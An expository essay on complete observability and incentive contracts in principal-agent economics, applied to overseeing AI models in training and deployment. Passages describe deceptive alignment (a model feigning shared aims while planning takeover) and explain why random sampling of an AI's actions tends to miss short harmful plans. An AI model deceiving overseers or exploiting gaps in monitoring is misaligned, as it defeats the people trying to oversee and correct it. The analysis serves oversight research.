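# Complete observability and incentive-based control: when seeing an agent's full state improves oversight

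## What an overseer can see and what it can reward

An overseer has complete observability when it can tell from its observations everything relevant to how well an agent is behaving. Incentive-based control means attaching rewards or penalties to results or conduct the overseer can measure. Both matter when an agent, either a person or an AI system, acts on an overseer's behalf and the two differ in what they know and perhaps in what they want. The overseer can be a homeowner, an employer, a regulator or a company that trains AI models. Economists call the overseer the principal, and the economist Stephen Ross saw elements of agency in practically every contract, including the one between a state and the people it governs.

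An overseer who cannot watch the work can still pay for the outcome, and much of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, starts from there. Arrow (1984) described the basic set-up in *The Economics of Agency*. Before the agent acts, the overseer announces a payment rule, which can depend only on what the overseer will later observe. The overseer does not see the action, and the outcome depends on both the action and chance. Chance is essential to the problem because without it the overseer could infer the action from the outcome, provided different actions lead to different outcomes.

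So an overseer can know something without observing it directly, provided that its observations leave only one possibility open.

### States and observations

The state, s, is everything about the agent and its surroundings that is relevant to how good the agent's conduct is. The overseer receives only an observation, o. An observation rule, P(o|s), gives the probability of observing o when the state is s. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) uses such a rule to model people who judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing all of it.

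Observability is complete when the observation o determines the state s, meaning that there is a function F such that F(o) = s whenever P(o|s) > 0. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) defines full observability this way for teams of decision-makers such as robots, and the definition also applies to an overseer.

Complete observability is possible with noisy observations, as long as no two states can produce the same one. A sound pump may hum at several pitches and a worn pump at several others, but if the two never share a pitch, a listener always knows which pump is running. Lang and colleagues note that, even without noise, an observation can be ambiguous because several states produce it. For example, a gauge that always reads "normal" both for a sound pump and for one that is about to fail can't be used to tell them apart. Partial observability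 ranges from a single overlap of this sort to what *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) calls non-observability, where every state produces the same observation.

Records help an overseer infer a state it cannot see directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is a goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the look-alikes. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten; otherwise it moves west. It stays put if there is no square in that direction. If it does not then see the goal, its probabilities become 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another eastward attempt with no goal in sight, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot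 has combined what it saw with what it knows about its own moves to distinguish between squares that still look identical. None of the three probabilities drops to zero, because any move can fail. An overseer with good records can make similar inferences, but the agent chooses the moves, so an overseer who does not see them has to guess those too.

Several observers can also see the full state together even if none of them sees all of it alone. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots on a grid, each of which knows its own position but cannot see the other. Their combined observations give the full state. Similarly, if a firm's accountant sees the invoices and its engineer sees the machinery, the firm benefits only if somebody combines what they know.

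### One repair, four things to observe

"Everything that bears on the agent's conduct" covers results, actions, the environment and the agent's internal state. Suppose a contractor comes to repair the heating in a cold house, replaces the circulation pump and sends a bill. The result is whether the radiators get warm. The actions are what he does in the cellar, and for how long. The environment includes the condition of the old pump, the pipes and the wiring. His internal state is what he has concluded about the fault and what he is trying to achieve.

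A perfect view of only one aspect of the repair would not let the homeowner fully judge the contractor's work. The radiators could be warm because the contractor installed a pump the house needed, installed one it didn't need, or made a five-minute fix and billed for an afternoon. A camera in the cellar would show the hours worked and the parts used, but not whether the old pump had to be replaced. A full survey of the old system would show that, but not whether the contractor tightened the joints behind the new pump. Even reading the contractor's mind might reveal only a sincere belief in the wrong diagnosis.

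Economists call services of this kind credence goods. The customer knows less than the seller about what is needed and, as *The effect of priming on fraud* explains, cannot observe the quality even afterwards. Sutter (2023) lists the ways to cheat: providing too much (overtreatment), providing too little (undertreatment) and charging for more than the customer got (overcharging). The camera exposes overcharging, and undertreatment often shows up in the result eventually. Neither the camera nor the result reveals overtreatment, because the evidence of it is in the old pump. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions an easy check for car repairs, which is to inspect the part the mechanic took out.

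*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) reports a field experiment with computer repair shops. Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and overcharging for working time. Insurance does not make a repair any harder to see. When the researchers surveyed repair shops, the main explanation was that insured customers are less likely to care about keeping the cost down.

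An AI model also has an internal state, which is stored in a computer, so an overseer with access can copy all of it. It consists of the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the numbers the model computes while it works on a particular input) and any chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts). An overseer can read the chain of thought as ordinary language, but not the weights or activations. An overseer can have all these numbers without knowing what they mean, and researchers dispute whether such access makes a model a "white box".

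### Hidden actions, hidden information and hidden goals

Arrow distinguishes two problems for an overseer, hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the overseer cannot see what the agent does. For example, a patient cannot check how diligent the doctor is, and shareholders cannot follow a manager's decisions in detail. With hidden information, the agent has observed something the overseer has not, so the overseer may see the action clearly and still not know whether it was the right one.

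Watching the agent more closely helps directly against hidden action. Economists use "first-best" for the best outcome attainable when the overseer can observe and enforce the agent's action. A better view of the action does little against hidden information, where the overseer has to obtain what the agent knows or find a reward that leads the agent to reveal it.

Arrow's example of a reward that does so is a monopoly utility with heavy and light users. (In his wide use of the terms, the utility is the principal and its customers are the agents.) The utility knows the proportions but not who is who. Suppose it offers a large package and a small one, each with a markup that takes the whole benefit from the users it is meant for. The heavy users will then buy the small package, which leaves them with something. To keep them on the large one, the utility has to lower its markup until

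V_H(x_H) − M_H = V_H(x_L) − M_L

where x_H and x_L are the sizes of the large and small packages, M_H and M_L are the markups, and V_H is a heavy user's benefit in excess of the cost of production. The left side is what a heavy user keeps from the large package, and the right side what the same user would keep from the small one. Customers now sort themselves, and the utility learns each one's type without having observed it. There is a price. The utility can raise its profit by shrinking the small package a little: it loses almost nothing on the light users and can charge the heavy users noticeably more, since their alternative has become less attractive. Light users end up with less than would be efficient. Incentives have done the work of observation, but at a cost that a utility able to identify its customers would not have imposed.

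All of this assumes that the overseer knows what the agent wants. Often it does not, and hidden goals can defeat a scheme that otherwise looks sound. Suppose a contractor earns the same margin on a cheap repair as on an expensive one, and the customer can verify what was done. The contractor has no financial reason to cheat, so standard theory predicts an honest repair. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) reports that experiments indicate the opposite. It traces the failure to differences in sellers' social preferences, meaning how much and in what way they care about other people's payoffs. When the seller earns the same either way, some other motive determines the choice, and the customer does not know what that motive is.

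The extreme case for AI systems is deceptive alignment, a hypothetical scenario from 2019 that Lang and colleagues mention. In it, a system deceives people into believing that it shares their aims while it plans a later takeover. Until the takeover, its results and visible actions could be faultless, and only its internal state would distinguish it from a system that did share those aims.

### What a reward does to the agent

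A paid worker wants and expects the reward. The bonus affects the worker's choice without changing the worker much, so an employer who withdraws it can expect the old choice to return. This is a simplification, and Arrow gives doctors as an exception. Their fees hardly depend on whether patients recover, although agency theory suggests that they should. Doctors act responsibly in good part because of a professional ethic they absorb during their education.

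Education is the closer comparison for a model in training, because rewards change the model itself and the change remains after the rewards stop. A reward here is a number that a training program computes from the model's behaviour and uses to adjust the weights, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model need not want the number or know that it exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function that would explain their choices. Further training then adjusts the model to score as high as possible on that function.

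A firm can stop losing money on a badly designed bonus by cancelling it, but a badly designed training reward changes the model itself, and that change remains after the reward is removed. Because the reward depends on what the overseer measured, two models with different goals earn the same score if they behave alike in every situation the overseer observes.

In Arrow's set-up, a reward always depends on something the overseer observes, so watching and rewarding are not strict alternatives. A homeowner can pay for a careful diagnosis only if the care leaves some visible trace. Better observation therefore gives an overseer more to reward, though the overseer may also see a good deal that it cannot write into a payment rule. Arrow gives the examples of executives and students, whose superiors and professors judge them on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Complicated contracts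 are also expensive to draw up, understand and verify, so the parties tend towards simple ones that ignore much of what they know.

### From record to response

Seeing an agent's state helps an overseer only if the relevant part is recorded, someone understands the record, and someone acts on it. A homeowner billed for a new pump may have the old one but not know what a worn bearing looks like. Or she may know, but not examine the pump until after the deadline for disputing the bill.

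The definition of complete observability requires only that a function from observations to states exists, even if nobody can compute it. When the observation is a complete copy of a model's weights, there is an enormous gap between such a function existing and anyone being able to compute it.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes how supervision can fail at each step. It treats detecting failures as essential, and understanding as what makes detection possible. An audit of past errors achieves nothing if the auditors cannot work out from the logs what happened. Watching in real time as a language model changes a complex system's code is of little use, because even the system's own developers often do not understand what a change will do. Some processes are too fast for a person to intervene, such as fuel injection in a running engine. A delay is sometimes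 harmless, as when a bank discovers a fraud afterwards and reverses the transaction. In some roles, a person only formally approves decisions that the system has in effect already made.

The same paper distinguishes between control and oversight, which regulations tend to blur. Manheim and Homewood define control as operational measures that work before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight that aims to prevent failures must ultimately work through control. For example, an alarm can prevent a failure only if someone can stop the machine.

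Manheim and Homewood class RLHF as control, because it shapes the model before anyone uses it, and liability for damage as oversight, because it applies afterwards. Both are incentive-based in the broad sense, so their distinction between control and oversight is not the same as the one between rewarding and watching. Some cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line is part of the control mechanism if the system includes the inspector, and is exercising oversight if the system ends just before the inspector's table. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided it states clearly which method it is using and what that method is meant to achieve.

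## What full observation of actions gains over payment by results

An overseer who can see and enforce an agent's action can pay a flat wage for the right one. If the overseer sees only the result, pay has to follow the result, and then luck as well as effort decides what the agent earns. The economist Bengt Holmstrom built the model that most later work on this problem starts from. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, asked when imperfect information about an agent's action improves on a contract that depends on the result alone. ("Moral hazard" is the economists' term for the trouble that hidden action causes.)

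### The model

Arrow described the basic set-up. The agent chooses an action a, which is easiest to think of as effort, before it knows how luck will turn out. Effort and luck produce a result x, measured in money. The overseer pays the agent s(x) and keeps the rest. G is the overseer's utility from money and U is the agent's. Effort reduces the agent's utility by V(a), which rises with a. The agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average.

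The overseer chooses a pay rule s and a target effort a so as to

maximise E[G(x − s(x))]

subject to

E[U(s(x))] − V(a) ≥ H (participation)

a is the effort that maximises E[U(s(x))] − V(a) (incentive)

where E is the average over luck. The participation constraint requires the job to be at least as good for the agent as its alternative, which is worth H. The incentive constraint is there because the overseer cannot see a, so it can only get the effort that the agent would choose for itself under the pay rule.

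An overseer who sees the action a can drop the incentive constraint by using what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which pays the agreed wage if the agent took the specified action and imposes a penalty otherwise. With a large enough penalty the agent complies, so the overseer can set the wage purely to share risk well, which achieves the first-best. If the overseer is risk-neutral, the wage is flat and the agent bears no risk.

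Payment by results can sometimes work as well as seeing the action. Holmstrom gives an example in which the result, x, is the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Any result below the agreed effort then proves that the agent shirked, so the overseer can penalize such results heavily without ever penalizing an agent that complies. Slight shirking will usually go undetected, but a large enough penalty still deters it. Holmstrom excludes such cases by assuming that any result possible at one level of effort is possible at every other, so a bad result is evidence of low effort but never proof.

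### The pay rule

Under that assumption, the best pay rule satisfies

G'(x − s(x)) / U'(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

The left side is the ratio of what one more unit of money is worth to the overseer to what it is worth to the agent. Paying the agent more makes an extra unit worth less to it, which raises the ratio, so pay is higher where the right side is higher. If the right side were the same for every x, the two parties would share risk optimally.

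λ is the weight on the agent's utility, which comes from the participation constraint. A higher λ means more generous pay whatever the result. μ is the price of the incentive constraint. Holmstrom proves that it is positive, which means that under the best available rule the overseer would still like the agent to work harder than it does.

In the last term, f(x, a) is the probability density of the result x at effort a, and f_a is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The ratio f_a/f is positive for results that extra effort would make more likely and negative for results that it would make less likely. Statisticians use the same ratio to measure how strongly an observation points towards a higher value of an unknown quantity. So the agent gets more than it would under ideal risk-sharing when the result suggests high effort, and less when the result suggests low effort.

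Low pay does not imply that the agent shirked, though. The overseer designed the rule and, as Holmstrom points out, can work out what effort a rational agent will choose under it. After a bad result, the overseer therefore knows that the agent did what it was supposed to do and was unlucky. It still has to pay less, because an agent that expected the same pay after a bad result would have worked less.

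### The repairman

Holmstrom illustrates the rule with a repairman whose effort a determines a machine's average running time before it breaks down. The actual running time x is exponentially distributed with mean a, and the machine earns the owner one unit of money for each unit of time it runs. The owner is risk-neutral, so G(w) = w. The repairman's utility from money is U(w) = 2√w and his cost of effort is V(a) = a². Welfare is the owner's expected payoff plus λ times the repairman's expected utility, with λ = 1/2.

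If the owner can observe effort, she demands a = 1 and pays a flat 1/4.

If she can observe only the running time, the pay rule takes over. For this distribution f_a/f = (x − a)/a², and the left side of the rule is simply √s, so

√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a²

An extra unit of effort raises the repairman's expected utility from pay by 2μ/a² and costs him 2a. He stops where the two are equal, so μ = a³ and √s(x) = λ + a(x − a). His pay then averages λ² + a⁴, where the flat wage would be λ². The a⁴ is what the owner pays to compensate him for risk, and it grows quickly with the effort she wants. Subtracting it from welfare and maximising over a gives

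4a³ + 2λa = 1

which has the solution a = 1/2 when λ = 1/2.

| | Owner observes effort | Owner observes only running time |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4 | (1/4 + x/2)², on average 5/16 |
| Owner's expected payoff | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Repairman's expected utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Welfare | 3/4 | 9/16 |

The lost 3/16 has two parts. Reducing effort from 1 to 1/2 while keeping the flat wage would cost 1/8, because the machine breaks down sooner and the repairman's lighter work offsets only part of that. The other 1/16 is the cost of risk. So two thirds of the loss comes from effort that the owner no longer tries to induce, because doing so would expose the repairman to too much risk.

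The repairman does better when nobody watches him, but only because the comparison holds his weight λ fixed. If it held his utility fixed instead, the owner would bear the whole loss from not observing him.

The repairman earns 1/16 if the machine breaks down immediately, 1/4 if it lasts exactly the average time, and 25/16 if it runs for four times the average. With an exponential distribution, about 63% of breakdowns come before the average, so he usually earns less than the flat wage even though he has done exactly what the owner wanted.

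### Seeing part of what happened

An overseer often has information besides the result. Holmstrom extends the example by adding a second component that the repairman cannot influence and whose failure also stops the machine. Its lifetime is also exponential, with mean k. He then asks what the owner gains from being able to tell which component failed.

Suppose that k = 1/2 and that the owner wants effort of 1/2, so that both components last equally long on average. With λ = 1/2 again, Holmstrom's formulas give the following pay rules. An owner who cannot tell which component failed pays 4x², which averages 1/2. An owner who can tell pays x² if the repairman's component failed and (x + 1/2)² if the other one did, which averages 3/8. An owner who saw effort itself would pay a flat 1/4. The repairman works equally hard and is equally well off in all three cases, so knowing which component failed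 saves the owner half as much as full observation would.

The repairman earns more for the same running time when the other component fails instead of his. Even then, his pay rises with the running time, because his own component lasted at least as long as the machine ran.

The same reasoning applies to information about the environment. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, an employer can't tell from the size of the harvest how hard the farm workers worked, so their pay should not depend on it beyond ordinary risk-sharing. Holmstrom concludes that, in theory, a signal about the circumstances is as useful as one about the agent's action, since the result depends on both. An overseer who cannot observe the agent can therefore still benefit from observing conditions such as the weather.

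### Which observations are worth having

The general result is the informativeness principle. Suppose that besides the result x the overseer can see a further signal y, at no cost. Holmstrom shows that y is worthless if the joint density of x and y can be split like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

and that otherwise both parties can gain from a contract that uses it. In the split form, effort appears only in h, which does not contain y. So anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. A coin toss is worthless for this reason, and so is a second copy of the same sales figures. According to the Nobel Prize (2016) committee's popular account, Steven Shavell published the result independently in the same year.

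Holmstrom's proof shows that even a very noisy signal y, such as one from casual supervision, can benefit both sides, although it makes pay more random. Take one result x and two readings of y, the first of which points to higher effort. The overseer pays slightly more after the first reading and slightly less after the second, keeping average pay the same. If the changes are very small, a risk-averse agent hardly minds the extra variation but has a slightly stronger reason to work. The overseer can use this stronger incentive to improve the contract and share the gain with the agent.

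A signal cannot make things worse in this model either, because the overseer can commit to ignoring it. Without that commitment, more observation can be harmful. In a counterexample by the economist Andrea Prat, an agent performs worse when the overseer sees its actions.

The principle needs a correction because Holmstrom's derivation uses the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain by working slightly more or slightly less. Agents are often tempted by larger changes, as when an academic thinks about staying at home for the day rather than leaving the office a minute early. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows that in such cases a signal can be informative in Holmstrom's sense and still have no value.

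One of their illustrations is a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that interests him but will probably fail. Recording his office hours would show whether he shirks. But if he is tempted by the pet project, he will work those hours anyway, so the firm needs to audit how he spent the money.

Chaigneau and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, global informativeness, which requires the signal to help distinguish the desired action from every alternative, not just the nearest ones. Even a signal that passes this test can be worthless. In their counterexample, the agent has two equally tempting ways to shirk. After a success, one reading of the signal is evidence against the first, and the other reading is equally strong evidence against the second. Paying more for either reading deters one kind of shirking and encourages the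 other by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. Any small change would upset this exact balance. They prove that, outside such coincidences, a globally informative signal has value whenever a flat wage would not secure the desired action. For an overseer deciding what to record, this means starting from what the agent is tempted to do, because a precise record of something else may be useless.

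### When seeing the action gains nothing

The repairman's contract is costly because he dislikes risk. The slides for Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), list two cases in which the first-best is attainable. In one, the overseer can verify the agent's choice and pays a fixed wage. In the other, the agent is risk-neutral and the solution is a rental agreement.

Suppose the repairman is risk-neutral and effort a costs him a²/2. He pays the owner a fixed rent and keeps everything the machine earns, so he chooses a to maximise a − a²/2, which gives a = 1. An owner who could see and enforce his effort would demand the same level. Under the rental, she can set the rent as high as 1/2, the entire expected gain, so she would gain nothing by observing him.

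But the repairman has to be able to pay. At effort 1, the machine breaks down before earning the rent about 39% of the time, and he has to cover the difference. If he has no savings, the owner can't enforce the agreement. Economists call this limited liability, and it makes observation valuable again even when nobody minds risk.

The value of measuring performance more accurately depends on how hard it is to motivate the agent. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot fall below zero. The best contract pays nothing until measured performance reaches a threshold, and above it the agent keeps the excess. A more accurate measure benefits the overseer directly, by reducing what they pay out for lucky errors, but it also changes the agent's incentive to work. If effort is easy for the agent, the overseer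 can set the threshold so high that the agent reaches it only by both working and being lucky. Removing the noise then removes the luck that made working worthwhile, so the overseer has to lower the threshold to restore the incentive. As the agent becomes easier to motivate, the total gain from accuracy falls towards zero.

### Paying for a better view

The informativeness principle assumes the signal is free and doesn't measure how much it is worth. No signal can be worth more than seeing the action itself, and Holmstrom cites an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which even seeing the action is worth almost nothing.

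An overseer can also save money by investigating only after a bad result or by checking at random. Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals the action exactly and the overseer can impose very large penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough to make the agent take the right action. Constant full observation is then a waste of money.

When the agent's possible losses are limited, the overseer has to balance monitoring against incentives. Demougin and Fluet (2001), in *Monitoring versus incentives*, assume that both parties are risk-neutral and that the agent's liability is limited. The overseer monitors less and uses stronger incentives if monitoring becomes more expensive or the agent can bear larger losses. To get more effort, it may use more monitoring, stronger incentives or both. In some cases the cheapest way is to weaken the incentives and monitor much more precisely.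 In an earlier working paper, *Monitoring, Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, Demougin and Fluet (1995) found that the liability limit always binds when the overseer chooses how much to monitor. If the agent still had something to lose, the overseer could increase the penalty and save on monitoring.

Processing data costs money too. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, consider an overseer that already has detailed records, such as recordings of call-centre conversations, and pays to turn them into ratings. The best system ranks the records by how strongly they indicate high effort and divides the ranking into consecutive grades. As processing becomes cheaper, the grades become finer and the average wage falls or stays the same.

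In one worked case, the agent chooses between high and low effort. High effort lowers its utility by c, and a wage w gives it utility √w. The expected wage is 27c² with two grades, 25c² with three, and 24c² with infinitely many, so pass or fail is nearly as good as the finest possible scale. An employer that could see effort would need to pay only c². In this example the records are weak evidence of effort, and processing them further cannot make up for that.

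Monitoring can also change whom an employer hires. In *Monitoring and Incentives in Sales Organizations*, Joseph and Thevaranjan model a salesperson who divides effort between internal work, which the firm can monitor cheaply, and external work, which it cannot monitor at all. Once the firm monitors the internal work, it can rely less on incentive pay and so hire people who are more cautious and accept lower wages. Total pay falls, but the salespeople now put too much effort into the work the firm can see.

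There is some field evidence that owners use better information about workers' actions as the theory predicts. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted tracking devices to commuter minibuses in Kenya and gave randomly selected owners access to the data. Those owners changed their drivers' contracts to get more effort and less risk-taking. Costs fell and profits rose. The contracts were not written for the passengers' benefit, however, and according to a World Bank blog post on the experiment, unsafe driving did not become less frequent, even though the owners also received safety data.

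### What the result assumes

The case for observing actions rests on four assumptions: the overseer knows which action is right, it can enforce penalties, it can commit to its pay rule, and the agent has fixed preferences that the overseer knows. Each assumption is open to some doubt even when the agent is a person. For AI systems, the first and last seem weakest.

A forcing contract has to specify the right action. The machine's owner can do that because she knows how effort affects running time and how burdensome that effort is for the repairman. Holmstrom also considers an agent that learns something about the task before it acts. This brings back the problem of hidden information, because the overseer can no longer tell whether to penalise an action just by seeing it. Someone who delegates a large programming task to an AI model is often in this position.

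According to the World Bank post, monitoring may do little for firms where weak legal institutions prevent them from punishing bad behaviour credibly. Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) point out that larger rewards may make the parties less likely to honour the contract, in which case the agent may work less. A developer who trains a model does not need a court, since the training program applies every penalty itself. But a forcing contract works through a threat that the overseer never has to carry out, because the agent understands it and complies, whereas training works only through rewards and penalties that actually occur. A penalty for something the model never did in training therefore has no direct effect. If checks are very rare, most bad conduct in training will go unpenalised and may even be rewarded.

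Commitment is also easier within training than outside it. An employer may be tempted to forgive a bad result it knows was bad luck, or to withhold a promised bonus, though Holmstrom expects firms to keep even unwritten promises to their staff because they care about their reputation. A training program applies its rule even if someone later regrets it. But a company that threatens to withdraw a misbehaving model may find doing so expensive if its customers depend on that model.

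Harris and Raviv (1979) describe the standard conflict as one in which the agent would rather work less, other things equal, and the overseer cares only about its own share of the payoff. In Holmstrom's model, the overseer knows the agent's utility from pay, U, and its disutility from effort, V. The overseer uses both to calculate the pay rule, and the contract does not change them. Nobody can write down U and V for an AI model. It is not clear that a model dislikes effort or risk, and its goals, if it has any, come from the same training that provides the rewards.

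Training algorithms are commonly designed to maximize average reward, so they treat a gamble as equal to its average payoff. Noise in the reward can make training slower and more expensive, but there is no risk-averse worker to compensate. There is also no limited liability, because the developer can make the training reward as negative as it likes. A model in training is therefore closer to the repairman who rents the machine than to the one who draws a wage. If the developer could use everything it cares about as the reward, then under Holmstrom's model it would have little reason to observe the trained model's actions as well. The machine's owner can reward everything she cares about because that is only the running time, which she can read off a clock.

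## Rewards and penalties when much of the agent's conduct is unseen

Few overseers can directly measure everything they care about. An employer catches some false expense claims and misses others. A school authority can count correct exam answers but has no such count of how curious the pupils have become. These overseers can still penalise the misconduct they catch and reward the part of the work they measure, but how well either works depends on what the agent can do unobserved.

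### When a penalty deters

Suppose that misconduct would gain an agent g, that the overseer detects it with probability p, and that an agent who is caught pays a penalty L but keeps the gain. Misconduct is then worth g − pL on average, so an agent who cares only about the average payoff abstains when

pL > g

Suppose a clerk could gain 5 by padding an expense claim and would lose 40 if caught. The employer deters him if p, the probability of catching him, is above 5/40, or 1/8. Checking one claim in seven is enough, provided that a check always exposes the padding. If a treasurer could transfer 1,000 to herself and would lose only 20 if caught, she would still gain 980 even if detection were certain, so no amount of watching would deter her.

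The employer could raise the penalty, but only up to what the agent has to lose. The employer could also try to recover the money. If a caught agent must also give back the gain, the condition becomes p(L + g) > g, so p must exceed g/(g + L). For the clerk, that lowers the threshold only from 1/8 to 1/9. For the treasurer, it makes deterrence possible, but only if the employer catches more than 98% of such transfers. Often the money can't be recovered because the thief has spent it.

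A large one-off gain therefore calls for prevention. A bank that requires two signatures for a large transfer, or caps what one employee can move in a day, reduces g and does not need a penalty to match it. Small repeated offences are much easier to deter. A clerk who pads twenty claims, each with a 1/8 chance of detection, has only a 7% chance of escaping detection on all of them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem for AI systems in an essay on controlling the options open to them. An overseer who lacks the resources to check everything a model does might check a sample. If the model can do serious harm in a few actions, there is a good chance the sample contains none of them. An overseer who checks one action in ten at random has a 73% chance of missing every action in a three-action plan, compared with about 0.5% for a fifty-action plan.

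Prevention is also difficult, because people have to know what to prevent. Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison and other protections to the bars. His main worry is that a very capable system could find strategies that people could not have anticipated, or could not recognise as harmful while the system was carrying them out. The bars might then have gaps that nobody knows about. He expects the problem to be much easier with systems of roughly human ability, because fewer such strategies are open to them.

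### Paying for the part that can be measured

Rewarding the measurable part of a job changes how the agent divides their time between that part and the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well, which is puzzling if each job consists of a single task. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and pupils' speech and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Such rewards can also lead to cheating. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

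In the simplest version of the model, a homeowner hires a contractor. The contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things she cannot measure, such as courtesy and care over details. He has no preference between the two, and he is happy to work up to a certain total without extra pay. The job is worth nothing to her if he ignores the unmeasured part.

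If she pays a fixed price, he works as many hours as he is happy to work and divides them as she asks. If she adds a bonus for timeliness, however small, every hour he spends on details costs him part of the bonus, so he spends none and the job is worthless. Charging him for being on time would be no better, because he would ignore timeliness and also work less overall. A fixed price is therefore the best contract of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom consider, in which pay is a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance.

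This holds even if the contractor is risk-neutral. A rental agreement, which solved the problem for the risk-neutral repairman, doesn't work here because the homeowner cannot transfer the value of careful work to the contractor when nobody can measure it.

The result is so stark because the model treats an hour on one task as a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus when the two tasks interfere with each other less, or even help each other. For a teacher whose work on basic skills is measurable and whose other teaching is not, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

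b = (B1 − B2 · C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 is the value to the school of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, and B2 is the value of an extra unit on other teaching. C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C12 is positive if more work on basic skills makes other teaching more burdensome, and negative if it makes other teaching easier. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the test scores. The formula assumes that the teacher would do some of both tasks without any bonus.

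The table gives the best bonus for some invented values, with B1, C11, C22 and rσ² all equal to 1.

| Effect of one task on the other (C12) | Value of unmeasured teaching (B2) | Best bonus (b) |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 (they help each other) | 1 | 6/7 |
| 0 (no effect) | any | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (they compete) | 1 | 2/7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3 | −2/7 |

When the tasks compete, the bonus falls as the unmeasured teaching becomes more valuable. In the last row, the school would like to charge teachers for high scores to push them towards the other work. That is unlikely to succeed if teachers can lower the scores without any loss to themselves, so the school does best with no bonus. Better tests would not help, because noise appears only in the formula's denominator, and the bonus in the fourth row would be zero even with perfectly accurate scores.

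Observing the other task would help. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus or penalty for the completion date, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do, although delays are common and very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. Similarly, manufacturers that pay by the piece tend to inspect the pieces carefully. So an overseer who can observe more of the work can more safely use stronger rewards.

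An overseer who can't observe the rest has two other options. One is to forbid competing activities, which is easier than measuring them. Many offices ban personal phone calls, and the model predicts the strictest bans in jobs where performance is hardest to measure. The other is to divide the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for incentive pay and another does the remaining tasks for a wage. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for everything else.

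The patterns that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fit the theory without proving it. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentives. But firms choose their own contracts and may have other reasons for their choices. For example, homeowners often change the design halfway through construction, which would make a clause tying the builder's pay to the completion date useless anyway.

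### Evidence from field experiments

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) used a field experiment to test what they call the "rational cheater model", in which employees shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the expected cost. They varied the monitoring of employees at a telephone call centre, rather than their pay, and looked at how this affected opportunistic behaviour. A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring. An employer who monitored everyone closely enough to deter a rational cheater would therefore be paying to watch many people who don't need it.

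*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a much larger experiment on corruption in road building. It involved 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800. Before building began, randomly chosen villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. The others kept the usual chance of about 4%.

To find out how much money had disappeared, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Since some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, he also had four short test roads built to measure normal losses.

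Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without a promised audit and 19.2% in villages with one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a p-value of 0.058, just short of conventional statistical significance. Including related works such as culverts and retaining walls raises the difference to 9.1 points, with a p-value of 0.034. One of Olken's other specifications puts the reduction for roads at only 4.8 points. The levels of missing spending are less certain than the difference between the groups, because they depend on the estimate of normal losses.

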